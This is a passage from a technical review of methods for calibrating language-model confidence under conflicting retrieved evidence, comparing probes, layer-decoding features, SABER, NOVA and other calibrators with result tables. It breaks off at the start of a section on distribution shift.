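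In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model had proposed one. The prediction rose when the prompt contained relevant documents or hints towards solving a maths problem, so a trained predictor can respond to evidence in the prompt. But this evidence was helpful, and a predictor whose output rises whenever a relevant document is present, whatever the document claims, would produce the same results and still miss conflicting evidence.

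### Decoding from every layer

A language model computes its hidden states in a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B, and normally calculates token probabilities only from the last. The logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post, applies the same calculation to an earlier layer. The result is roughly the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Liu, Jain and colleagues studied six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At every layer, they recorded the entropy of the token probabilities, and the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model eventually wrote. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used these features to predict whether the answer was right. A second classifier used the hidden state from the best single layer at the first token of the answer.

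The baseline for both classifiers was asking the model for a confidence between 0 and 100, either before or after it answered. The table gives the AUROC and, for each model, shows only the better of these two ways of asking. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

| Model | TriviaQA: asking | TriviaQA: all layers decoded | TriviaQA: hidden state | MMLU: asking | MMLU: all layers decoded | MMLU: hidden state |
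|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, asking the model worked about as well as the best classifier on TriviaQA but far worse on MMLU. The classifiers' advantage over asking depends on the model and the kind of question.

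The paper's headline accuracy for a classifier on the hidden state at the first token is about 75%. Averaged over the six models, accuracy is 74% on both TriviaQA and MMLU, where always guessing the more common outcome would give 63% and 62%, respectively. Liu, Jain and colleagues also write that hidden states do nearly as well as the decoded features. That holds for accuracy, but on TriviaQA the average AUROC is 0.68 for hidden states and 0.81 for decoded features. The comparison is uneven because the decoded features cover all layers and the hidden state comes from just one.

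The intermediate layers seem to help predict correctness. Entropy and negative log-probability at the last layer were the most important features in every model, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than classifiers that used only the last layer.

All of these classifiers were trained and tested on questions without documents, so they say nothing direct about conflict. Liu, Jain and colleagues did test documents separately, with a measure that needs no training on correctness:

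$$\Psi=\mathrm{ECS}-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{PKS}.$$

The external context score (ECS) is the similarity between the model's output and the parts of the document it attended to most. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the model's feedforward blocks, which are thought to store facts, change its predictions. $\lambda$ puts the two scores on the same scale. Each trivia question was paired with a correct document and a version in which an LLM had replaced the answer. On average over four models, $\Psi$ was higher for the correct document on 79% of the questions. Stated confidence rose more with the correct document than with the altered one on only about 20%.

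Ties probably explain why the second figure is below chance. Writing "90" in both cases counts as a failure, and models tend to repeat round numbers. The result for $\Psi$ suggests that internal signals can respond to a false document when stated confidence does not. It does not show that $\Psi$ can detect a false document in practice, because the test compares two documents that are known to differ in a single respect, while a deployed system has one set of documents and no correct copy to compare it with.

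### Agreement between the layers

Subramani and colleagues also decode every layer, but they examine how early the model's output settles. An answer that forms gradually over the second half of the layers may deserve more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few, even if both end with the same probability. A calibrator that uses only the confidence score lacks this information.

The MICE method decodes a complete string from each layer and uses a separate language model to measure how similar its meaning is to that of the final output. In Llama 3 8B, roughly the first two-thirds of the layers produce text that looks random, and the later layers produce text that gradually becomes more similar to the final output. The classifier receives one similarity score per layer, 31 in this model, plus the generation probability of the tool call. That probability excludes formatting tokens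 such as "action:", which appear in every call and only add noise.

Generation probability was still the most important feature, about three times as important as any other in the random forest. With logistic regression, probability alone worked about as well as the full set of features. The gains over the score-only baselines were therefore clearest for the random forest, and at the highest penalty for mistakes they were statistically significant for only two of the three models.

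MICE does not need much data. With 300 training examples, the random forest outperformed a smoothed score-only calibrator trained on all 1,500. With 150 or fewer, the score-only calibrator was better, as expected, because it has one feature to fit instead of 32.

### Pushing the hidden state until the answer changes

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) test how easily a small change to the model's last hidden state would change its answer. Their method, CCPS, takes the hidden state $H$ from which the model computed a token $t$ and finds the direction in which that token's probability falls fastest:

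$$J=\nabla_H\bigl(-\ln P(t\mid H)\bigr),\qquad d=\frac{J}{\lVert J\rVert}.$$

It then moves the state in five equal steps, $H_s=H+\varepsilon_s d$, up to a distance of 20, and recomputes the token probabilities after each step. The features include the original entropy, how much the probabilities change, and the distance at which a different token becomes the most probable. A small neural network uses these features to estimate the probability that the whole answer is right.

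Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the calibrator on a large mixture of question-answering datasets and tested it on MMLU with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's token scores, and Calibration Tuning, which trains the model further to judge its own answers. The table shows AUROC, with ECE in brackets.

| Model and format | LitCab | Calibration Tuning | CCPS |
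|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.77 (0.11) | 0.63 (0.11) | 0.77 (0.07) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, multiple choice | 0.65 (0.46) | 0.65 (0.12) | 0.82 (0.06) |
| Mistral Small 24B, multiple choice | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.83 (0.06) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, multiple choice | 0.67 (0.43) | 0.52 (0.45) | 0.83 (0.06) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 0.66 (0.09) | 0.71 (0.09) | 0.69 (0.08) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, open-ended | 0.63 (0.34) | 0.69 (0.09) | 0.67 (0.07) |
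| Mistral Small 24B, open-ended | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.68 (0.11) | 0.71 (0.07) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, open-ended | 0.62 (0.28) | 0.56 (0.23) | 0.66 (0.09) |

CCPS had the lowest ECE in every row. Its ranking of answers was clearly better on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, which are closer to those a retrieval system handles, its AUROC was at most 0.71, and Calibration Tuning beat it on two of the four models.

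It is not obvious that stability would reveal a conflict. Take a token that can only be "95" or "36", and let $w_{95}$ and $w_{36}$ be the vectors that the model multiplies with $H$ to score them. If the final calculation is linear, the fastest way to lower the probability of "95" is to move from $w_{95}$ towards $w_{36}$, and the lead changes at the distance

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\ln\bigl(P(95)/P(36)\bigr)}{\lVert w_{95}-w_{36}\rVert}.$$

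The numerator is the log-odds of the answer. If one passage dominates and "95" has probability 0.95, the numerator is 2.94 whether or not the passages conflict. With a full vocabulary the features contain more than this, but they are all computed from the last hidden state. The perturbation can make information in that state easier for a small classifier to use, but it cannot recover a disagreement that earlier layers have resolved.

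Neither CCPS nor MICE has been tested on contradictory documents in these papers. For that, one has to turn to calibrators trained on conflicts.

### Do hidden states reveal more than the text?

A high AUROC does not show that a calibrator needed the hidden states, because a classifier that recognises hard questions can predict many errors without any access to the answering model. The choice of baseline therefore matters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe and 0.66 for a baseline that uses prompt length. The gap is large, but prompt length is only a crude measure of difficulty.

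Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a much stronger baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combining the text of the prompt and the answer, token probabilities, agreement between samples and other features of the output. They then added a prediction from the hidden state and measured the improvement. The questions were about cybersecurity. In the recall task, a model had to name the standard identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The table gives AUROC.

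| Task and model | Everything except hidden states | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The hidden state predicted errors far better in the recall task than in multiple choice, but in recall it added almost nothing to the baseline. A classifier given only the identifier already reached 0.983 for Qwen, because the same invented identifiers could occur in both training and test data. That left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice gains are more informative, but they shrink when the baseline improves. Llama often explained its choice, and when the baseline was also given the explanation, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

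A text classifier has even more to use when the reasoning is long. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. A hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The differences were statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the team had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

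Output probabilities are also strong predictors of correctness. Carmichael (2026) reports in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for output confidence removes an average of 60% of a probe's signal across 14 models. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes with confidence scores on models that write code. The probe scored slightly higher than token entropy for one model (0.842 versus 0.838) and lower than log-probability for another (0.677 versus 0.703). In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most three percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise.

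*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that word frequencies and text length predicted the correctness of a model's second attempt with an AUROC of only 0.59, so shallow features of the text cannot explain what its probes found. But logistic regression on word frequencies is a weak way to classify text, and Subhnil and colleagues got better results from boosted trees than from logistic regression on the same eleven features.

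Another possibility is that probes mostly detect how hard a question is for models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from the hidden states of another model that had read the same question. In most cases, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own. This could simply be because the models tend to fail on the same questions, as they were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

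Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for facts, and none for maths. The advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that the states reflect whether that particular model has recalled the fact.

The information available to a calibrator depends on the kind of knowledge conflict. When two passages disagree, a classifier can detect the conflict by reading them, without access to the model's hidden states. If a passage instead contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the text contains only one side of the conflict. The hidden states may contain the other, although one could also run the model again without documents and compare the answers.

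Even then, what a model recalls can be false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when false answers draw on a model's learned associations, their hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, and standard detectors fail on them. False answers without such associations form separate clusters and are easier to detect. A probe may therefore show that a passage contradicts something the model has learned without showing which is wrong.

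## Calibrators and training methods designed for conflicting evidence

To be useful when evidence conflicts, a confidence score has to reflect both the disagreement and how likely the chosen side is to be right. Researchers have tried to estimate that likelihood using trust in the document, a classifier trained on past mistakes, the model's review of its own reasoning, and further training of the model itself.

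### Rescaling uncertainty by support from the context

Soudani and colleagues turned their five axioms into a correction for existing uncertainty scores. The model answers the question once without documents ($r_1$) and once with the context $c$ ($r_2$). A classifier rates from 0 to 1 how far the two answers agree, $\mathcal{E}(r_1,r_2)$, and a second model rates how well the context supports each of them, $\mathcal{R}(c,r_1)$ and $\mathcal{R}(c,r_2)$. The correction multiplies the uncertainty $U$ of the second answer by a factor that depends on these three ratings:

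$$U^{\text{new}}=\bigl(k_4-k_1\,\mathcal{E}(r_1,r_2)-k_2\,\mathcal{R}(c,r_1)-k_3\,\mathcal{R}(c,r_2)\bigr)\,U.$$

They chose the weights by trying many combinations on 300 questions with known answers from each dataset, looking for a high AUROC and as many satisfied axioms as possible. The values $k_1=0.05$, $k_2=0.05$, $k_3=0.90$ and $k_4=1.20$ were best on every dataset. The table gives the factor when every rating is exactly 0 or 1.

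| What happens | Agreement | Support for old answer | Support for new answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps an answer that the context supports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| It switches from an unsupported answer to a supported one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| It keeps an answer that the context contradicts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| It switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
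| It switches between two unsupported answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

The correction can cut uncertainty by 80% but raise it by only 20%, so it mainly lowers uncertainty for answers that the context supports. A 15% rise is often too small to satisfy the axioms on conflict. For example, when Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer on PopQA, its average semantic entropy was 4.10 without documents and 3.38 with them. Axiom 2 requires uncertainty to rise above 4.10 in this case, but a 15% increase brings 3.38 only to 3.89.

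The results for semantic entropy fit this pattern. They come from the best version of the correction, in which MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, rated the support. The last two columns give the share of questions on which uncertainty rose as the axiom requires.

| Dataset | AUROC | Axiom 2: kept a contradicted answer | Axiom 4: switched to a contradicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.675 → 0.759 | 33.8% → 32.5% | 36.1% → 46.9% |
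| TriviaQA | 0.734 → 0.798 | 35.8% → 49.8% | 54.8% → 67.2% |
| PopQA | 0.638 → 0.725 | 31.5% → 31.5% | 29.0% → 41.2% |

AUROC improved by 6 to 9 points on all three datasets, but compliance with axiom 2 improved on only one. Soudani and colleagues see the AUROC gains as evidence that satisfying the axioms leads to better scores. Most of the improvement has a simpler explanation. If the documents are true, an answer they support is usually correct, and 90% of the correction's possible reduction depends on whether the documents support the answer.

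The same feature makes the correction dangerous when a document is false. If a model adopts the forum joke about glue on pizza, the joke supports the new answer and the correction cuts the model's uncertainty by 70%. The correction also would not help when two passages contradict each other, because each passage supports its own answer and the factor would be about 0.20 or 0.25 whichever answer the model picked. Soudani and colleagues assume that neither situation occurs, which limits the correction to document collections that someone has already checked.

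### A learned risk of being confidently wrong

Han and colleagues did not assume that documents are true. They trained a classifier to recognise answers that are wrong despite a confidence above 0.7, and combined its estimate of that risk, $r(x)$, with the model's confidence, $c(x)$:

$$s(x)=(1-\alpha)\,c(x)-\alpha\,r(x),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

Suppose two answers both have a confidence of 0.95, but the classifier assigns them risks of 0.1 and 0.6. Their scores are then 0.425 and 0.175, so the system answers the first question more readily. The score only ranks answers and is not the probability that an answer is right.

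The classifier is a logistic regression whose inputs are the confidence, the entropy, the difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no", and embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the question and the pages. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and each combination of pages, using 80% of the 920 health questions, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy in the two hardest conditions on the questions that the system chose to answer.

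| Target share of questions answered | Wrong page only: confidence | Wrong page only: combined score | Wrong page first: confidence | Wrong page first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 47% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 39% | 73% | 80% | 94% |

The gains range from 7 to 33 points with only the wrong page and from 4 to 14 points with the wrong page first. The comparison is slightly uneven because some models gave the same near-certain confidence to so many answers that no threshold could separate them. With only the wrong page, for instance, Qwen3-4B answered 78% of the questions at all three targets when confidence was used to decide which to answer. But among the models that answered a similar share of questions with either score, the gains at the 25% target are about as large, at 33 and 13 points.

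Qwen3.5-9B, the model whose confidence already responded well to two conflicting pages, had little to gain when the wrong page came first. Its accuracy changed by −1, +1.5 and +2.5 points at the three targets. When it was given only the wrong page, a case where its confidence was poor, it gained 29 points at the strictest target.

The classifier and the confidence score also complement each other. At the 25% target, ranking answers by the classifier alone gained 24 points when only the wrong page was given and 5 points when the wrong page came first. Combining the two gained more in both cases.

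Han and colleagues also tested a version of the classifier that they call cross-condition. Its inputs came from the same condition as the main classifier's, but it was trained to predict on which questions confidence had dropped by more than 0.3 from its level with the correct page alone, rather than which answers were confidently wrong. With only the wrong page, it had an AUROC of 0.460 for detecting errors, compared with 0.718 for the main classifier and 0.478 for confidence. With the wrong page first, the figures were 0.581, 0.725 and 0.655. These results don't test whether a classifier transfers from one kind of evidence to another, but they are good evidence that a drop in confidence is a poor substitute for a label of right or wrong. Models often adopt a false answer without losing confidence, so a classifier trained on such drops can treat the most dangerous errors as safe.

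The bigger difficulty is that each classifier works only for the combination of pages it was trained on. To choose the right classifier, a system would have to know that its only page is wrong, and then it could just discard the page. The six models answered 82% of all the questions correctly with no page, which is better than 73% on fewer than a quarter of them. Han and colleagues have shown that confident errors leave detectable traces, but a classifier trained on all the conditions mixed together would be a fairer test of whether a deployed system can use those traces.

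It is also unclear what those traces are. If the training and test questions share health topics, the classifier can learn from the embeddings which topics a model tends to get wrong, without comparing the pages.

### Hidden states of the uncertain tokens

Zhou and colleagues found that misleading passages produced wrong answers with low uncertainty, so they used the uncertainty score to select tokens in the answer rather than to measure correctness. They averaged the selected tokens' hidden states and trained a small classifier, or probe, on the result to predict whether the answer was right. They compared this probe with probes on other tokens and with scores that need no training. The table averages AUROC over their three models.

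| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty from raw token scores | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the exact answer tokens | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Probe on one token chosen by uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Probe on an average of selected tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

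A probe on the last token did as well as the averaged probe, which Zhou and colleagues conclude is the best overall. Both had a mean of 0.77 over all nine combinations of model and dataset. Selecting tokens by their uncertainty therefore seems to add nothing over simply using the last token, perhaps because the last hidden state can draw on the whole answer.

The advantage of probes over log-probability also depends on the questions. It is large on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, and almost absent on TriviaQA. This is probably because a model can assign high probability to errors it has learned.

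In the conference paper, Zhou and colleagues report the probes' results on these three datasets only, not on the misleading passages that motivated the method. A model may represent a false answer copied from a passage quite differently from one recalled from training, so good results on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that the probes would work when sources conflict. Zhou and colleagues also have no principled way to pick the layer in advance, though the best probes usually used a middle one.

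### Two answers and two predictions

A single estimate of correctness can tell a system to abstain, but not whether the model would have done better without the document. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, therefore judge two answers to every question, one from the model's memory and one from the document. Their system, SABER, works as follows:

1. The model reads the question alone, and SABER records a hidden state, $h_q$.
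2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document, with an instruction to treat the source in question as reliable.
3. The model rereads each chain with a prompt that asks whether the reasoning is factually reliable. SABER averages the hidden states over the chain, and then over the three chains from each source, to get $h_m$ for memory and $h_c$ for the context.
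4. Two small neural networks estimate the probability that each answer is right: $\hat p_m=f_m(h_q,h_m,h_c)$ and $\hat p_c=f_c(h_q,h_m,h_c)$.

SABER returns the answer with the higher estimate if at least one estimate exceeds the threshold of 0.5. If neither does, it abstains or, in a mode that always answers, still returns that answer. The two estimates are not constrained to be consistent, so both can be 0.8 for incompatible answers, even though at most one of those answers can be right.

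To get labels, Zhu and colleagues ran four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 69,000 question-document pairs and checked both answers against the reference answer. They used 80% of these pairs for training and put each question in only one part of the split. The documents came from five collections, several of which contain conflicts that researchers constructed. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B in the mode that always answers. The preference training row shows results for CR-DPO, which trains the model further on pairs of better and worse responses to conflicts.

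| Method | ConFiQA | ConflictQA | ConflictBank | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.2 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 80.8 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary RAG | 57.0 | 46.8 | 69.4 | 57.1 | 46.7 |
| Preference training | 47.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| SABER | 58.4 | 53.5 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 52.1 |

SABER's clearest success was on ConflictBank, where it scored almost 11 points higher than ordinary RAG. It answered 97% of questions correctly when only the document led to the right answer, and 88% when only the model's memory did. Ordinary RAG almost always followed the document, so it got 100% of the first group right but only 2% of the second.

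On Natural Questions, preference training did 9 points better than SABER, possibly because SABER can only choose between two answers, while a retrained model can write a new one. With the other three models, SABER led by 4 to 14 points on the same dataset. With 242 test questions, none of these gaps is very precise.

When SABER could abstain, it answered 65% of all test questions for Llama-3.1-8B and got 16% of those wrong. Under the scoring rule that Pham Van and Tran also use, it scored 0.44 points per question. The best alternative, a prompt that warned the model the document might be unreliable and allowed it to say "I don't know", scored 0.25.

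Zhu and colleagues judge SABER by its decisions rather than by ECE, but their results at different thresholds allow a rough check of its calibration. Answers with an estimate above 0.95 should be wrong less than 5% of the time. They were wrong 4.1% and 4.5% of the time for the two Qwen models, and 7.5% and 7.8% for the two Llama models. SABER's highest estimates are thus slightly overconfident for the Llama models, possibly because it always picks the higher of two imperfect estimates.

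### What SABER's predictors learn

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of SABER to find out which ones mattered. A version that used only $h_q$, without information about the document or the reasoning, was on average 2.8 points less accurate than versions that used only the reasoning. But its mean accuracy was 13.4 points lower on the two kinds of one-sided question, where only memory or only the document leads to the right answer. Choosing a side therefore depends heavily on the reasoning, while much of the overall accuracy is available from the question alone. Using three chains of reasoning instead of one raised accuracy on one-sided questions by up to 3.2 points.

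A predictor that reads only the question can still learn that the model's memory tends to be right on trivia and that the document tends to be right on questions like those in ConflictBank. This helps only if new questions follow the same pattern. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained SABER on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. They counted ConFiQA's three parts as separate datasets. The table gives accuracy on ConflictBank.

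| Model | SABER, ConflictBank included in training | SABER, ConflictBank left out | Ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 | 52.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.5 | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

SABER lost between 8 and 25 points and fell below ordinary RAG for every model. On the dataset where it had been most successful, following the document every time would have worked better. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the transferred SABER with whichever prompt handled one-sided questions best, and SABER was more accurate in 19 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

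They attribute the drop to ConflictBank's long synthetic passages, which the other datasets lack. A difference in how often the documents are right may also have contributed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the document's answer is correct on 67% of the questions in ConflictBank and on about 47% in the other datasets combined. A predictor trained on the others would then underestimate how often ConflictBank's documents are right. Pham Van and Tran's log-odds correction could fix that underestimate, but not a change in what reliable documents look like.

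The losses were smaller elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracy losses of roughly 3 points or less on typical datasets, although three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on one part of ConFiQA. On ConflictQA, overall accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, but accuracy on one-sided questions fell by 19 to 25 points, so the ability to choose a side declined most.

Pham Van and Tran also propose a learned selector. It cannot rely only on how far the predictions with and without the context diverge, because their test found that divergence does not show which side is right. True and false documents can both change a model's predictions. Soudani and colleagues obtained a related result when, in one version of their correction, they replaced the rating of support with a measure of how much the context had changed the model's token probabilities. This slightly lowered AUROC for semantic entropy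 on all three datasets and had mixed effects with other scores.

SABER's labels avoid this problem because they record whether each answer was right, not whether the answers differed. But it is unclear whether SABER needs the hidden states, because none of the ten methods that Zhu and colleagues compare it with is a trained classifier that reads the question, the document and the two chains of reasoning as text. That comparison matters because strong text classifiers have nearly matched hidden-state probes on other tasks.

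### Training the model to judge its passages

Liu and colleagues use NOVA to train the answering model to state its confidence more accurately, whereas a calibrator leaves that model unchanged. They teach the model a rule for contradictory passages, called Conflict Independence, and to ignore irrelevant or unhelpful passages.

The training questions come from HotpotQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote passages that support a wrong answer, passages that share the topic but do not answer the question, and irrelevant passages. Liu and colleagues grouped passages into sets of three, some with a correct passage and a contradiction, some with a correct passage and harmless noise, and some with no useful passage. The model to be trained then wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and whether the passages agreed, gave an answer, and stated its confidence.

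An automatic filter kept only responses that contained correct judgments of the passages and followed the matching rule. For each question, it then selected the remaining response whose confidence had the smallest squared error. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the roughly 2,000 selected responses.

Choosing the confidence score with the smallest error after the outcome is known favors extreme scores. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts. On a correct attempt, a well-calibrated confidence of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, but a confidence of 100% has an error of 0, so the filter selects the overstatement. The training set can still contain a reasonable balance of high and low scores, but it will have few examples of justified moderate doubt.

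The next table compares NOVA with simpler methods on test questions whose passages were generated in the same way. "Labels only" means fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence figures without the written judgments. The last column uses agreement between samples from the untrained model. Each cell gives average ECE over four datasets, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Rules in the prompt | Labels only | NOVA | Agreement between samples |
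|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 (0.61) | 0.31 (0.67) | 0.35 (0.69) | 0.27 (0.75) | 0.34 (0.66) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 (0.73) | 0.32 (0.70) | 0.32 (0.72) | 0.26 (0.77) | 0.41 (0.61) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 (0.66) | 0.37 (0.62) | 0.44 (0.60) | 0.31 (0.68) | 0.19 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 (0.65) | 0.39 (0.57) | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.34 (0.72) | 0.17 (0.71) |

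NOVA improved both measures for every model and did better than training on labels alone. Liu and colleagues infer that the gains come from learning to reason about noisy passages and not from copying confidence figures. That is plausible, but a model trained on labels alone also learns to answer without written reasoning. This could especially harm the two DeepSeek models, which had been trained to reason at length, and they are the two that got worse when trained on labels alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of NOVA's advantage comes from judging passages better and how much comes from reasoning before answering.

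Calibration can be improved partly without training. For Llama-3.1-8B, putting the rules in the prompt achieved about two-thirds of NOVA's reduction in ECE. For the two DeepSeek models, agreement between samples gave a much lower ECE than NOVA, although it requires several responses to each question. Even after training, the average ECE was 0.26 to 0.34, which is a large error for a score that users are supposed to read as a probability.

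One test question is about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence, even though its response noted that the passages disagreed. After training, its response again noted the contradiction, but concluded that the passages could not be relied on and gave a confidence of 10%.

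Liu and colleagues ran several tests of generalisation. All the training questions came from HotpotQA, so the other three datasets in the averages were already new to the model. On two of those datasets, with five passages instead of three, NOVA lowered the mean ECE over the four models from 0.28 to 0.20. With real Wikipedia passages from a standard retriever, it lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.30. The second result matters more because no language model wrote the passages. But ordinary search results often have other faults, such as lacking the answer, so the lower ECE is not specific evidence that the models respond better to contradictions.

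A further analysis grouped the artificial test questions by the rule that applied. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.34 when NOVA's responses replaced the untrained model's only on questions covered by the conflict rule, and to 0.35 when they did so only on questions with no helpful passage. Better handling of conflict therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. The analysis cannot isolate what each rule contributed to training, because all of NOVA's responses came from a model trained on the full set of rules.

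Accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 1.7 points in three models but fell by about 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest improvement in ECE. Liu and colleagues present NOVA as a way to improve confidence, not answers, but a drop of that size may be unacceptable for some uses.

### Cost, access and labels

The methods make different demands on whoever runs them. The table covers both the work for each new answer and the information needed beforehand.

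| Method | Extra work per answer | Access to the model | Information needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction based on the axioms | An answer without documents, two ratings of support, and the samples for the original score | Text, plus token probabilities for some scores | 300 questions with answers per dataset; true and consistent documents |
| Combined score from Han and colleagues | One small classifier | Token probabilities | Questions with answers; the combination of true and false pages |
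| Probe from Zhou and colleagues | One small classifier | Hidden states | Questions with answers |
| SABER | Six chains of reasoning and six self-evaluations | Hidden states | Questions with answers, and documents that are sometimes wrong |
| NOVA | Written judgments before the answer | Weights during training, text afterwards | Questions with answers; the type of every training passage |

SABER takes relatively little compute to train but can take a lot to use. Training its predictors for all four models took less than 0.6 hours on one graphics processor, plus about 15 hours to compute the hidden states, compared with about 72 hours for preference training. But every new question requires up to 1,536 tokens of reasoning, often for an answer of a few words. Preference training and NOVA use most of their compute before deployment.

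The choice of method depends as much on access to the model as on cost. A company that uses a model only through a commercial API usually cannot read its hidden states, which rules out SABER and the probes. It can still apply the correction from Soudani and colleagues to a score based on agreement between samples, or ask the model to state its confidence. Liu and colleagues argue for NOVA on the grounds that the provider does the training and users only have to read the confidence figure in the answer.

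The labels may be the hardest requirement to meet. Soudani and colleagues assume that the document is right, and Han and colleagues train a separate classifier for each known combination of right and wrong pages. SABER needs only a reference answer to grade the model's answers from memory and from the document. NOVA needs labels for the type of each passage, but only during training.

All of these methods require questions with a single accepted answer. Most of the real disagreements that Cattan and colleagues found may not have such an answer. A calibrator trained to predict "correct" has no suitable label for these questions, so a system would first have to recognise them.

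## How calibrators fail under distribution shift

SABER did well on ConflictBank when its training data included that dataset, but did worse than ordinary RAG when the training data left it out. Every calibrator has some version of this problem, because it is trained on one set of answers and is then used to score another. The remedy depends on how the two sets differ.

### Three things that can change

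Let $z$ stand for the features a calibrator reads and $y$ for whether the answer is right. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

$$P(z,y)=P(y)\,P(z\mid y)=P(z)\,P(y\mid z).$$

Sometimes only the share of correct answers, $P(y)$, changes, while correct and incorrect answers each look the same as before. The calibrator then still ranks answers equally well, but its probabilities are too high or too low.

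Sometimes the input distribution $P(z)$ changes while $P(y\mid z)$ stays the same. For example, a calibrator trained on short passages may have to score answers drawn from long ones. A perfect estimate of $P(y\mid z)$ would still be correct, but the calibrator was trained on few such cases and has to extrapolate.

The most serious change is in how features relate to correctness. In tests by Han and colleagues, the models' confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the models read the correct page, but not when they read only the wrong one. A calibrator that learned in the first case to treat high confidence as a sign of correctness would fail in the second. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this change, because detecting it requires checking which answers are right.

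Real shifts usually combine all three. Separating them still helps because, unlike a changed link, a changed share of correct answers is easy to adjust for.

### When only the share of correct answers changes

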